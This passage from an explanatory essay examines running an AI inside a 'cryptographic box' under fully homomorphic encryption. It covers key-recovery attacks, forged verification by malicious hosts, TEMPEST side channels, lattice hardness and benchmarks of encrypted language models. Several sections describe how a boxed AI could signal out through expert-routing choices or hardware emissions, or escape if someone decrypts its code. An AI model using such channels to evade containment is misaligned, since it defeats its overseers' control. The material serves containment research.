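A one-time program would solve this in general, since its recipient can run it only once, on an input of their choice. Green explains that software alone can't do this because the recipient can save a copy of the whole computer before the run and restore it afterwards, and the program will behave as if it were running for the first time. The sender can prevent this by taking part in every run, which is roughly what a threshold committee does. Otherwise, the program needs a device whose memory the recipient can't restore.

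In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed a very simple piece of hardware called a one-time memory. It stores two strings, outputs whichever one the user requests, and erases the other. If each memory holds the two labels for one input wire of a garbled circuit, the user can get only one label per wire and so can run the circuit on only one input. A program with 80,000 input bits would need 80,000 memories, though one small device could hold many of them. As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built one.

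He and his colleagues looked for a substitute in the security hardware of phones and cloud services, which can store a key behind a password and erase it after too many wrong guesses. Suppose the sender puts one label in a store with the password "0" and the other in a store with the password "1", allows one guess per store, and shuffles the two. An honest user tries the same password on both and gets one label. A cheater can try "0" on the first store and, if it opens, try "1" on the second. This yields both labels half the time, so a secure version needs many more stores for each bit.

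### Destroying the key

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* considers shredding the secret key because a computer that uses the key may leak it. Christiano notes that people would then need "another new primitive" to reveal the final message. An obfuscated release program could be that primitive, if it worked.

The kill switch described earlier also depends on destroying the key. With a 3-of-5 key, three holders can end all decryption by erasing their pieces, because the remaining two pieces are not enough. One proposal would give a piece to every person on Earth and require every piece for decryption, so that anyone unhappy with the AI could shut it off by deleting theirs. Anyone could also shut it off by accident. However many holders there are, nobody can be sure that a person who claims to have erased a piece didn't keep a copy.

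If every copy really is gone, the AI's memory and future answers stay unreadable as long as the cipher is secure. The host can still keep running the AI, because bootstrapping needs only the encrypted copy of the key. To stop the run, someone has to switch off the machine or delete the ciphertexts. Erasing the pieces does not protect answers that people have already read. Any functional key or obfuscated release program that was already handed out will keep opening new answers after the original key is gone.

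## How the secrecy could fail

Restricting what a key can open doesn't help if an attacker can work out the full key. Someone with that key and a copy of the host's ciphertexts could read the AI's memory and every rejected answer. They could also decrypt the AI's code and run it on an ordinary computer, outside the box. A curious operator of the host, or an outsider who has copied its data, would gain directly from the key. The AI can't use a key from inside the box, so it gains mainly if someone outside decrypts its code and runs it.

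### Decrypted results that reveal the key

The attacker in the guessing game sees ciphertexts but never a decrypted result. In practice, people often share decrypted results. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that sharing decrypted results from CKKS, the scheme for decimal numbers, can reveal the secret key.

CKKS leaves the noise in the decrypted answer as a small rounding error, so sharing that answer can reveal information about the secret key. For example, on the clock with 17 hours and with the secrets x = 3 and y = 5, the sender encrypts the number 4 by adding it to 2x + 7y, which is 7, then adding an error of 1 and publishing 12. The key holder subtracts 7 and gets 5, which is close enough to 4. If the key holder then announces the 5, anyone with the ciphertext can subtract it from 12 and learn that 2x + 7y is exactly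 7.

Suppose the sender also encrypts 6 using 4x + y, which is 0, and an error of −1. The ciphertext and the announced decryption are both 5, so the observer learns that 4x + y is exactly 0. The observer now has two exact equations and can solve for x = 3 and y = 5. In an exact scheme, the key holder would have rounded the error away before announcing the result, so the observer's equations would have stayed slightly wrong.

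Li and Micciancio's attacker knows the inputs and the function, and only observes the ciphertexts and the decrypted result. The attack worked on averages, variances and approximations of two functions common in machine learning, in all the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS. It took a few seconds even with long keys. The guessing game used in the original security proof for CKKS left out decrypted results, though the proof itself was correct and the libraries had no bug. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter game, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees the decryptions of honestly computed results.

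In one of their examples, a group of hospitals pools encrypted patient records. An investigator asks for a legitimate statistic and uses the answer to calculate the key to all the records. The operator of a cryptographic box's host could do the same if they learn the approved answer. Releasing very few answers doesn't always prevent this either. Li and Micciancio proved that for every number k there is an approximate scheme that is secure for k decryptions and completely insecure after one more.

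Jung Hee Cheon, one of the designers of CKKS, and two colleagues replied within weeks in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020). They asked which applications the attack really affects. *Making CKKS More Secure*, a note from the developers of the open-source FHE library OpenFHE, refers to "some special practical applications". The attack fails if the key holder never shares a result. But people build a box to get answers they can use, and using an answer can reveal part of it, as when a company manufactures the AI's drug.

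The repair is to add random noise to the result before releasing it, so that an observer can't separate the original error from the added noise. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that this works if there is enough noise. The usual level of security, at which an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations, requires roughly 75 bits of noise. That makes about the last 23 decimal digits of each number unusable, so keeping the same accuracy means carrying about 23 more digits. A somewhat weaker definition of security, which they consider adequate, requires only about 45 bits. They also proved that using substantially less noise than their formula requires would make the encryption vulnerable again.

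The noise must match the largest error that the computation could produce, even if the usual error is far smaller. Li and colleagues broke a version that matched the noise to the actual error in each ciphertext, because the amount of noise then reveals something about that error. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) describes successful attacks on systems that followed Li and colleagues' formula but used an average-case estimate of the error in it. This makes it harder to run an AI under encryption, since the worst-case error over billions of operations may be much larger than any error that occurs in practice.

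### When exact schemes make mistakes

Until 2024, cryptographers generally thought that exact schemes were immune. Then, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues recovered the key of a simple encryption scheme based on learning with errors, and showed that the attack extends to BFV, BGV and TFHE in their basic forms. Another group published similar findings the same year. These schemes are vulnerable because they are exact only while the noise stays below its limit, and an observer who sees a wrong answer learns that the noise has passed it.

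For example, on a clock with 1,000 hours, a remainder near 0 decrypts to 0 and a remainder near 500 decrypts to 1, with the boundary at 250. An attacker encrypts 0 without knowing the scheme's error, which is 3. Adding 83 copies of the ciphertext gives an error of 249, so the sum still decrypts to 0. With 84 copies, the error is 252 and the sum decrypts to 1, which the attacker knows is wrong. The size of the original error must therefore be 3, the only whole number that fits both results. A similar test reveals whether the error was positive or negative, which gives the attacker another exact equation about the key.

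A designer can prevent this by choosing settings that make wrong decryptions extremely rare and by refusing computations that exceed the noise limit, but this slows the computation. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* explains that designers had tolerated occasional errors because doing so saves a good deal of computing time and memory.

Making decryption errors rare does not secure every design. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, examined a bootstrapping method that is orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. They recovered the key within ten minutes for every existing version, and within one minute for some, even when decryption almost never failed. Their fix adds essentially no computing time. This suggests that anyone building a box should be slow to adopt the newest and fastest bootstrapping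 methods.

All these attacks need decrypted results. An arbiter's verdict, rounded to 0 or 1 and correct with near certainty, gives an observer very little information to use in such an attack. Using a new key for every run would also limit the damage, because results from one run would reveal nothing about the key for another.

### Why the key holder must refuse most requests

The attackers so far saw only the results of honest computations. No fully homomorphic scheme is secure against an attacker who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. In the strongest version of the guessing game, the attacker can request the decryption of anything except the one ciphertext they have to identify. With FHE, they can win immediately by adding an encryption of zero to that ciphertext, which gives a different ciphertext with the same message, and requesting the decryption of the new one.

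In the integer scheme with the key 1,001, suppose the ciphertext is 7,014, which encrypts 1. The attacker adds 3,005, a published encryption of 0, and submits the sum, 10,019. The nearest multiple of the key is 10,010, and the distance of 9 is odd, so the attacker receives the answer 1.

FHE ciphertexts are malleable, meaning that anyone can alter one so that the message inside changes in a known way. Secure messaging systems deal with this by rejecting every altered ciphertext. FHE can't do that, because the host computes by altering ciphertexts. The key holder therefore has to decide which ciphertexts to decrypt, and can't tell by looking at them.

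### A host that runs the wrong computation

FHE hides the data from the host but does not prove that the host followed instructions. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) points out that nearly all FHE schemes and applications assume a host that may try to learn the data but does follow instructions. A malicious host can return wrong answers and can use the key holder's responses to recover the key.

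In a box, such a host could replace the arbiter's verdict on each run with one digit of the encrypted secret key. If the key holder announces each supposed verdict, a few thousand runs could reveal a key of a few thousand digits. Christiano's rule that everyone stops at the first failure limits this leak as tightly as it limits the AI's own messages.

Before decrypting anything, key holders can demand a proof that the host ran the computation correctly. Verifiable computation supplies such proofs, the most general kind being the SNARK. Making a SNARK for an FHE computation takes a lot of computation, because the host must also prove that it carried out each bootstrapping correctly, and existing proof systems are poorly suited to such steps. *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method for BGV and BFV, but still describes making verification faster than doing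 the computation oneself as a challenge for the field.

Some designers tried a method that needs less computation, hiding test questions among the real ones. In 2024 Chatel and colleagues published VERITAS, whose simpler version fills half of the places in a packed ciphertext with copies of the message and the other half with check values. The client knows the right results for the check values and keeps their positions secret. The client accepts the output if the check results are right and the results for all the copies agree. In a box, the check values could be harmless programs that the key holder has already run in plaintext.

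Cheon and Jang (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* that the host can cheat without learning the positions. Suppose the message is 5, the checks are 2 and 9, and the client wants each number squared, but the host wants to add 1 to each instead.

| | Check | Message | Message | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Agreed result | 4 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
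| Host's own result | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Marker for repeated values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forged result | 4 | 6 | 6 | 81 |

The host computes every row under encryption. It compares the inputs with one another, producing an encrypted 1 wherever a value is repeated. It uses these markers to select its own result for the message and the agreed result for the checks, just as a circuit selects the outcome of a branch. The client sees 4 and 81 in the right places and two matching copies, so it accepts 6 instead of 25. With fully homomorphic encryption, this attack always succeeds.

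VERITAS has another version, which hides the message and the check value in one polynomial. The polynomial's value at 0 is the message, and its value at a secret number α is the check. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number t, say 7. The host computes the honest polynomial F and a forged one, G, and returns

H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) − G(Y))·Y⁶.

At Y = 0 the second part vanishes, leaving the forged answer. The client chose α from the numbers 1 to 6, and the sixth power of any of these is 1 on a clock of 7 (for instance, 3⁶ = 729 = 104 × 7 + 1). H therefore equals F at Y = α and passes the check without the forger needing to know α. For larger computations, this attack relies on a procedure in VERITAS in which the client helps to keep the polynomials short.

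Cheon and Jang also attacked vADDG, a scheme in which a server applies a secretly keyed function to encrypted inputs. With the suggested settings, the client shuffles ten check inputs among eleven copies each of 105 real ones. The server can alter the results for a random 1/32 of all possible input values, again under encryption. It escapes detection if none of the ten check inputs is in that set (a 72.8% chance), and it changes a real result if at least one of the 105 real inputs is (a 96.4% chance). Multiplying these probabilities gives the 70.2% success rate that Cheon and Jang report. The designers had aimed to limit an attacker's chance of success to around one in 2⁸⁰.

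Limiting the depth of the computations a host can perform would block some of these forgeries. A box for an AI can't use that defence, because the AI's own computation needs bootstrapping, which removes the limit. The key holder must instead rely on full proofs, or repeat the run on independent hosts and compare the results.

If nobody checks the host, a dishonest operator gains the most. The AI could also gain if a forged or mistaken verdict released a message that the arbiter had rejected, but it can't cause the mistake from inside the box.

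### Radio waves and other side channels

A proof about ciphertexts does not protect a machine that leaks plaintext, as the US Army and Navy discovered in 1943. Their teleprinters enciphered each message by combining it with a tape of random characters that was never reused. This method, the one-time pad, has perfect secrecy. Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer did the combining. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a partly declassified history by the US National Security Agency, a Bell researcher noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory whenever a mixer under test advanced. He could read the message from the spikes.

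The Army's Signal Corps didn't believe that anyone could exploit this in the field. Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, recorded for an hour, and three or four hours later produced about 75% of the plaintext.

Accounts differ on how far the signals carried. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a history website, gives the range of the mixer's radio pulses as at least half a mile (800 metres). The NSA history gives only two distances for this machine, the 80 feet in New York and the distance of about a quarter of a mile at which the CIA read plaintext in 1951. The CIA read it along the signal line, so a wire carried the pulses. The history uses the phrase "a half mile or more in some cases" about radio emissions from electrical equipment in general. The half-mile figure for the mixer probably comes from conflating these passages.

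Bell's engineers modified the mixer, but containing the signals meant enclosing almost the whole machine, which made it hard to cool and maintain. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine and told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across. A later rule required 200 feet in every direction, a figure NSA calls quite arbitrary, chosen because most stations could manage it. When the cryptologists tested their other cipher machines, all of them radiated. They also kept finding new kinds of leak, including fluctuations on the power line and the sound of the machinery. Lampson's doubts about listing every channel also apply to hardware.

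The mixer leaked because it handled plaintext. Military engineers call signals that carry plaintext "red" and keep them away from encrypted signals, which they call "black". Navy Radio's *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security* describes this rule for teleprinters. A server that runs an AI without homomorphic encryption is red throughout. Its emissions depend on what the AI is computing, so an eavesdropper may learn something from them, and an AI that knew the hardware might manipulate them to send a message.

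The host of a cryptographic box is entirely black, meaning that it handles only encrypted data. An eavesdropper who recovered every digit it processed would have only a copy of the ciphertexts, which the attacker in the guessing game already has. The reduction therefore covers the host's emissions, including any that the AI might try to use as a signal, so nobody has to shield the host to keep what the AI computes secret.

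The key holder's computer is still exposed to eavesdropping. It makes the keys, encrypts the AI's code and later decrypts the answer, and each step involves data an eavesdropper would want. Even a computer with no network connection can leak signals through radio waves, sound or its power supply. NSA considers a leaked key the worst possible outcome for a cipher machine, and the same is true here because the key decrypts everything on the host.

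The key holder's computer is much smaller to guard than a data centre. It may need to run for only minutes during the host's months of work, and its owners can keep it in a shielded room far from the host. Splitting the key helps further, since an eavesdropper would have to listen at several sites. Such precautions still need testing. The NSA found that ordinary soundproofing tiles made cipher machines easier to overhear, because the tiles removed echoes that had blurred the recordings.

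An outsider near the key holder's computer has the most to gain from its emissions. The AI slightly influences these emissions because the computer decrypts the AI's approved answer. But the AI can only choose which acceptable answer to give, so the limit of log₂(M + 1) bits also applies to the emissions.

### How firm the mathematics is

No one has proved that learning with errors is hard, so confidence in its hardness rests largely on years of failed attempts to solve it. Designers enter their settings into a program called the lattice estimator, which works out how many operations every known attack would take. If the fastest would take more than about 2¹²⁸ operations, they usually regard the settings as secure. The estimator can't account for attacks that nobody has thought of.

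FHE also needs riskier settings than simpler ciphers do. Deep computations need a large clock face to give the noise room to grow. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, the cryptographer Nigel Smart gives examples of clock faces with about 2¹⁰²⁴ hours for BGV and 2⁶⁴ for TFHE. Unlike RSA, which gets harder to break with larger numbers, learning with errors gets easier to break with a larger clock face if the number of secrets and the size of the errors stay the same.

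Smart also notes a gap in the theory. The original proof that ties learning with errors to lattice problems applies only if the errors, on the scale the proof uses, exceed twice the square root of the number of secrets. BGV might have 2¹⁵ secrets, so its errors would have to exceed 362, but they are about 5. The proof therefore doesn't support the settings people use with BGV, though this doesn't mean that BGV is weak. TFHE's errors are around 2³², far more than the proof requires.

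Bootstrapping with a single key also assumes circular security, which means that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe. The guessing game doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker chooses the messages without knowing the secret key and so can't choose the key as a message. For example, a secure scheme could be changed so that the encryption procedure outputs the message in plaintext whenever the message is the secret key. The altered scheme would still pass the guessing game, since no attacker will guess the key by luck, but anyone who encrypted the key for bootstrapping would reveal it. Nobody would build such a scheme on purpose, but it shows that passing the guessing game isn't enough evidence of circular security.

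#### The quantum attack of April 2024

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that he said could solve learning with errors efficiently for certain settings. Five days later, Smart checked the stated conditions and concluded that the attack seemed to apply to BGV but not to TFHE. He stressed that he was not an expert in quantum algorithms and that nobody had reviewed the paper.

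Over the next few days he found more obstacles. For small errors like BGV's, the attack would need an enormous number of equations, but a public key supplies a limited number. An attacker can make more by combining the ones they have, but each combination increases the errors, which makes the attack harder. By 17 April Smart thought that the attack didn't apply to BGV after all.

In the next update to his paper, Chen wrote that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a bug in the ninth step of the algorithm, and that he didn't know how to fix it. Smart reported this on 19 April, nine days after the paper appeared. For most of those nine days, the best public advice to someone running an AI under BGV would have been that a future quantum computer might break the encryption.

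#### The claims of May 2026

In April and May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University posted four papers that claimed quantum attacks on several lattice ciphers. One target was ML-KEM, the main US standard for key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The papers don't attack an FHE scheme, but CKKS and many versions of BGV and BFV share the algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM efficient, so a real attack on that structure could threaten them too.

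Ivezic (2026), in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, examined the papers with the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler. Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells advice on such threats, and he did not offer the article as a complete rebuttal. The most serious fault they found is that the attack on ML-KEM extracts its answer from a mathematical object that is identical for any two users who share the same public matrix, even if their secrets differ. The answer therefore can't reveal anybody's secret.

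They also found other errors. Luo's summary says that about 1,400 error-corrected qubits would be enough, but his own formulas give nearly three million. The claim about the cipher NTRU depends on a fifth paper that Ivezic could not find. Luo also ran no tests on toy examples, although the smallest would run on an ordinary computer.

Two specialists then confirmed fatal flaws, according to an update of 25 May. Daniel Apon, who used to work on cryptography at the US standards agency NIST, agreed that the target is independent of the secret key. Thomas Espitau added that the method produces the wrong kind of mathematical object, and that Luo had misreported a result from a paper Espitau co-wrote. As of that date, Ivezic knew of no published formal rebuttal.

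Neither episode weakened learning with errors. But a valid attack on it would be worse for a box than for most other uses of encryption. A bank that changes its cipher protects its future messages, and many of its old ones soon lose their value. An encrypted AI could be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, and a new cipher would not protect copies already taken. An operator who had secretly kept a copy could wait until someone found an attack, then decrypt the AI and run it outside the box. Only schemes that don't rely on a mathematical problem being hard would rule this out, and they have their own difficulties.

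## What it costs to run an AI under encryption

The long keys and wide noise margins that keep an encrypted AI secret also slow it down. In 2026, running a language model under encryption on the fastest systems took thousands of times longer than running it in plaintext on similar hardware. These systems encrypt the user's question but not the model, so they skip some of the work that a cryptographic box would need.

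### Larger numbers

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs neural networks under CKKS, the scheme for decimal numbers. With its settings, a fresh ciphertext is a pair of lists, each of 65,536 whole numbers of up to 1,446 bits, which takes up about 24 megabytes. One ciphertext holds 32,768 decimal numbers, so each takes up almost 5,800 bits, about 360 times the 16 bits that AI developers commonly use. The host has to process the extra bits in every addition and multiplication.

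Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext saves work only when they all need the same operation. Neural networks constantly add numbers in different positions, and the host can't pick out a single number, so it must rotate the whole list. To add 3, 1, 4 and 2, it rotates the list by two places to get 4, 2, 3, 1 and adds the two lists to get 7, 3, 7, 3. Rotating that by one place and adding again gives 10 in every position. Each rotation produces a ciphertext encrypted under a rearranged version of the secret key, and the host must convert it back to the original key using public data called evaluation keys. For AI, these keys usually take up 10 to 50 gigabytes.

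Reading so much data can take longer than computing with it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Nvidia's RTX 5090 can do about three times as many whole-number operations per second as its H100, but the H100 reads its memory nearly twice as fast. The H100 finished in 15.0 seconds and the RTX 5090 in 17.8. The paper attributes most of the difference to steps that read large keys and constants.

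### Bootstrapping

Jayashankar and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, on a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The run needed 5,890 bootstraps and took 241 seconds on a single B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. One bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on that GPU, so bootstrapping probably took about 85 seconds, or a third of the total. The same calculation for BERT-Base puts bootstrapping at about half of the total.

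Choosing carefully when to bootstrap can save a lot of time. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), four optimisations cut the bootstraps needed for each new token from 11,751 to 1,072 and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544.

### Reading memory without knowing the address

An ordinary program reads an item from memory by giving its address. The host of a box can't see the address, so it has to multiply every item in memory by an encrypted 1 or 0, depending on whether the address matches, and add up the products. One of Christiano's readers calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would therefore run at least 500 million times slower. Christiano agreed that it would be very slow, but thought that languages such as Lisp were much better suited to encryption than C. He guessed that with more efficient encryption, a large Lisp program might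 run ten times slower on twenty times as many processors.

Oblivious RAM hides which item a program reads without accessing every item. It stores the items in shuffled positions and moves an item to a new random position each time it is used, so an observer sees only a random-looking sequence of positions. In a common design, reading one of half a billion items means accessing a few hundred. But the host needs the current position in plaintext to find the item. In a cryptographic box, the key holder would have to decrypt a position for every memory access, perhaps billions of times, which would give a dishonest host many chances to extract the key.

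Neural networks largely avoid this problem. An ordinary network uses all its weights for every token, in an order that does not depend on the data, so the host can always determine what to read next. The same reader said a simulated neural network would be "perfect" for this reason.

The exceptions come at the beginning and end of each step. A language model first looks up the token's list of numbers in a table. According to *MOAI* (2026), Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and represents each one with 4,096 numbers. An ordinary program copies one row of the table, but an encrypted lookup has to use the whole table, which takes more than 500 million multiplications. At the end of the step, the model scores every possible next token, and the host has to select one without seeing the scores. In many encrypted systems, the user's computer does the lookup in plaintext and decrypts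 the model's output. A box can't use this shortcut, because nobody is supposed to see the AI's intermediate output.

### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several separate networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. The model therefore uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, which saves a lot of computation.

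Running only the chosen experts no longer saves computation under encryption if the routing has to stay secret. Suppose each of 60 layers has 64 experts and the router picks one. To run only that expert, the host must know which one it is, and a choice among 64 carries six bits. The AI could then send 360 bits per token by controlling which experts the host runs. To hide the choice, the host must run all 64 experts and select one result under encryption, as it does with the outcomes of a branch. The amount of computation then depends on all the weights in the model, including those it would normally not use.

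*ROSETTA* (2026) cites a system called CryptoMoE that uses "balanced expert routing". Balancing can help with a long prompt, because the workload reveals nothing if every expert always processes the same number of tokens. The host still has to send each token to its expert under encryption. Balancing helps little when the model writes one token at a time, since every expert must then process either that token or a dummy.

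### Replacing functions with polynomials

Functions other than addition and multiplication need a polynomial substitute, as the sigmoid did in Trask's network. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the hardest function to replace is softmax, which sets how much attention each earlier token gets. Softmax raises e to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

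Exponentials and division are hard to approximate over a wide range, so designers start with smaller scores. Suppose the scores are 4 and 0. Halving them gives 2 and 0, whose softmax is 0.881 and 0.119. Squaring these values gives 0.776 and 0.014, and dividing by their sum gives 0.982 and 0.018, the softmax of 4 and 0. The host can therefore halve the scores until a simple polynomial works, then square and rescale the results once for each halving. Each round still involves a division, but over a narrower range of values.

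Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a formula that shows why the range matters. For an allowed error of τ, a polynomial of degree

h·(C/τ)^(1/s)

is enough, where h is half the width of the range and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. A range ten times as wide may therefore need a polynomial of ten times the degree. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and a single large value can widen the range for all the numbers in a ciphertext.

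One remedy is to mix the numbers before they reach the polynomial. A suitable mixing step turns the list 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, halving the largest value without losing information. Fan and colleagues build this step into the weights beforehand, so it takes no extra time during the encrypted run.

They choose the range for each polynomial by running the model on sample text in plaintext, and note that later inputs may still fall outside it. This is awkward for a box, because its makers want to avoid running the AI in plaintext. The makers could choose very wide ranges, but the AI would then run more slowly. If a value still fell outside its range, the AI would probably produce nonsense, and the box's makers would learn only that the arbiter had rejected the answer.

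### Measured speeds

Encrypted language models have become much faster since 2024. De Castro, Polychroniadou and Escudero proposed an early system in *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The team behind NEXUS, another early system, reported 51.84 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on four A100s, which are older Nvidia GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that this figure was an estimate that added up the times for separate layers and left out the time spent moving data.

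THOR, published in 2025, ran all of BERT-Base on a 128-token input in 602 seconds on one A100 GPU. You et al. later ran THOR's published program in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, making it 24.5 times faster just by organising the work better.

Jayashankar and colleagues timed three networks on a B200 with and without encryption. The last column gives the ratio of the two times.

| Network | Encrypted | Plaintext | Slowdown |
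|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (small image classifier) | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | about 230 |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | about 5,700 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 241 s | 0.02 s | about 12,000 |

The slowdown for ResNet-20 is probably low because such a small network leaves most of the GPU idle in plaintext. With eight B200s, the Llama run took 43 seconds but used more total processor time. In *SoK*, a survey of 20 systems for models of up to 8 billion weights, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) also put the gap at roughly a factor of 10,000. Most of them work for Duality, a company that develops FHE.

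Other groups have since beaten these times or come close. Fan et al. needed 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B on one H100. You et al. needed 94.5 seconds on the same kind of GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s. Jayashankar et al. report 0.03 seconds for a plaintext run on an H100, so the fastest encrypted run on a single H100 is now about 3,000 times slower than plaintext.

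These timings cover only reading the prompt and computing the first new token. Writing an answer takes much longer, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) estimated 33 seconds per new token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s. They timed one of the model's 32 layers, multiplied by 32, and left out the final choice of token. They encrypted only the last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens in the prompt. In a box, the whole prompt would become encrypted as soon as it was combined with the encrypted weights.

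The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* is closer to what a box needs. It selects each token, looks it up and feeds it back under encryption, so nobody decrypts anything until the answer is complete. Running GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, on H100s, it took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. At that speed, a 900-token answer would take almost six days.

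Comparisons between such systems need care. *Cachemir* (2026) reports an encrypted cache that saves a model from reprocessing old tokens, but it calculates the times for rival systems from the number of operations. Some systems that seem fast encrypt only part of the work. With Zama's *Inference* software, for example, the user's computer carries out attention and other non-linear steps, and exchanges about 18 megabytes with the server for every token of a 1-billion-weight Llama model.

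Models have lost little accuracy under encryption in the published tests. In Jayashankar and colleagues' tests, the encrypted ResNet-20 classified 91.4% of images correctly and BERT-Base scored 69.3% on a standard language test, both the same as in plaintext. *MOAI* reports only a negligible loss for Llama-3-8B. Most of these tests require only a single judgment, though, and small errors have more chances to affect a long answer. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* reports some steps at which the encrypted model chose a different token from the plaintext one.

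### Encrypting the weights too

Jayashankar, Fan, Park and their colleagues all let the host read the model's weights. A box has to encrypt the weights, because a host that could read them could run the AI outside the box. People might trust the host not to do that, but then Christiano's security argument, which depends on hiding the program from the host, would no longer fully apply.

In CKKS, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) that stands for a·s + b, where s is the secret key. To multiply it by a readable weight w, the host multiplies a and b by w. If the weight is itself a ciphertext, (c, d), the product is

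(a·s + b)(c·s + d) = ac·s² + (ad + bc)·s + bd.

This takes four multiplications instead of two and leaves three parts instead of two, so the host needs an evaluation key to turn the result back into a pair.

Jayashankar and colleagues multiplied two encrypted 128-by-128 tables in 40.8 milliseconds on a B200. That is about 100 million useful operations a second, counting additions, compared with 8.5 billion for the Llama run with readable weights. Tables this small can't use a GPU efficiently, and Park and colleagues cite newer methods designed for large encrypted tables, so the real slowdown may be much smaller than this eightyfold gap. But a box would probably still be noticeably slower than the published systems.

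Encrypting the model's weights would also take more storage. In plaintext, Llama-3-8B's weights take up 16 gigabytes. Encrypted at 5,800 bits each, they would fill 5.8 terabytes, even if the host needed no duplicates. Jayashankar and colleagues used unencrypted weights, which took up 112 terabytes in the format that encrypted multiplication requires. They compressed these to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns, but that method wouldn't work on encrypted weights, which look random.

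### Encrypted training

Training changes the weights at every step, so a host that trains an AI under encryption has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout. It also has to work backwards through the network to calculate each correction, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. As the weights change, values can drift outside the range where a polynomial approximation is accurate, as happened in Dahl's experiment.

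Research on encrypted training still focuses on limited versions of the task. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) covers fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. It uses LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added tables with less than 1% as many numbers. This is useful for a hospital that wants to adapt a public model to private records, but it would not help people who fear that an AI might become dangerous during its original training.

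### Dedicated chips

A chip designed for encrypted arithmetic could avoid some of the waste. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called DPRIVE to develop such chips, and Intel worked on one called Heracles under it. Chips of this kind should also be compared with GPUs, which are already far better at encrypted arithmetic than ordinary server processors.

Jayashankar and colleagues compared their eight B200 GPUs with published designs for dedicated chips. The GPUs roughly matched one design, CraterLake. The fastest design, a set of eight Cinnamon chips, was 4.4 times as fast as the GPUs. The figures for the dedicated chips came from simulations, because nobody had measured the designs in silicon. Jayashankar and colleagues also say the designs can't run a model like Llama-3-8B, because it doesn't fit in their memory. If a future chip kept the 4.4-fold advantage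 on large models, it would reduce a 12,000-fold slowdown to about 2,700-fold.

Companies that sell FHE hardware make bolder claims. Cornami's *Post-Quantum Private LLM* says that GPUs can't handle encrypted workloads because they spend too long moving data. The timings above contradict this, although moving data is one of the main things that slow them down. Cornami (2025) also announced an encrypted language model with the software firm DESILO and promised "real-world speed and accuracy". This claim is hard to assess without an independent test of a named model on stated hardware.

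### An estimate for a large model

A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A processor that does 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would produce a token in 0.0004 seconds in plaintext. The first three rows of the table multiply this time by assumed slowdowns. The other rows scale up measured times in proportion to the number of weights.

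| Basis | Slowdown | One token | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 10,000 | 4 s | 11 hours |
| Assumed | 100,000 | 40 s | 4.6 days |
| Assumed | 1,000,000 | 400 s | 46 days |
| You and colleagues, reading a prompt on one H100 | 23,000 | 9 s | 26 hours |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, reading a prompt on one B200 | 59,000 | 24 s | 2.7 days |
| Park and colleagues, writing on eight RTX 4090s | 1,200,000 | 470 s | 55 days |

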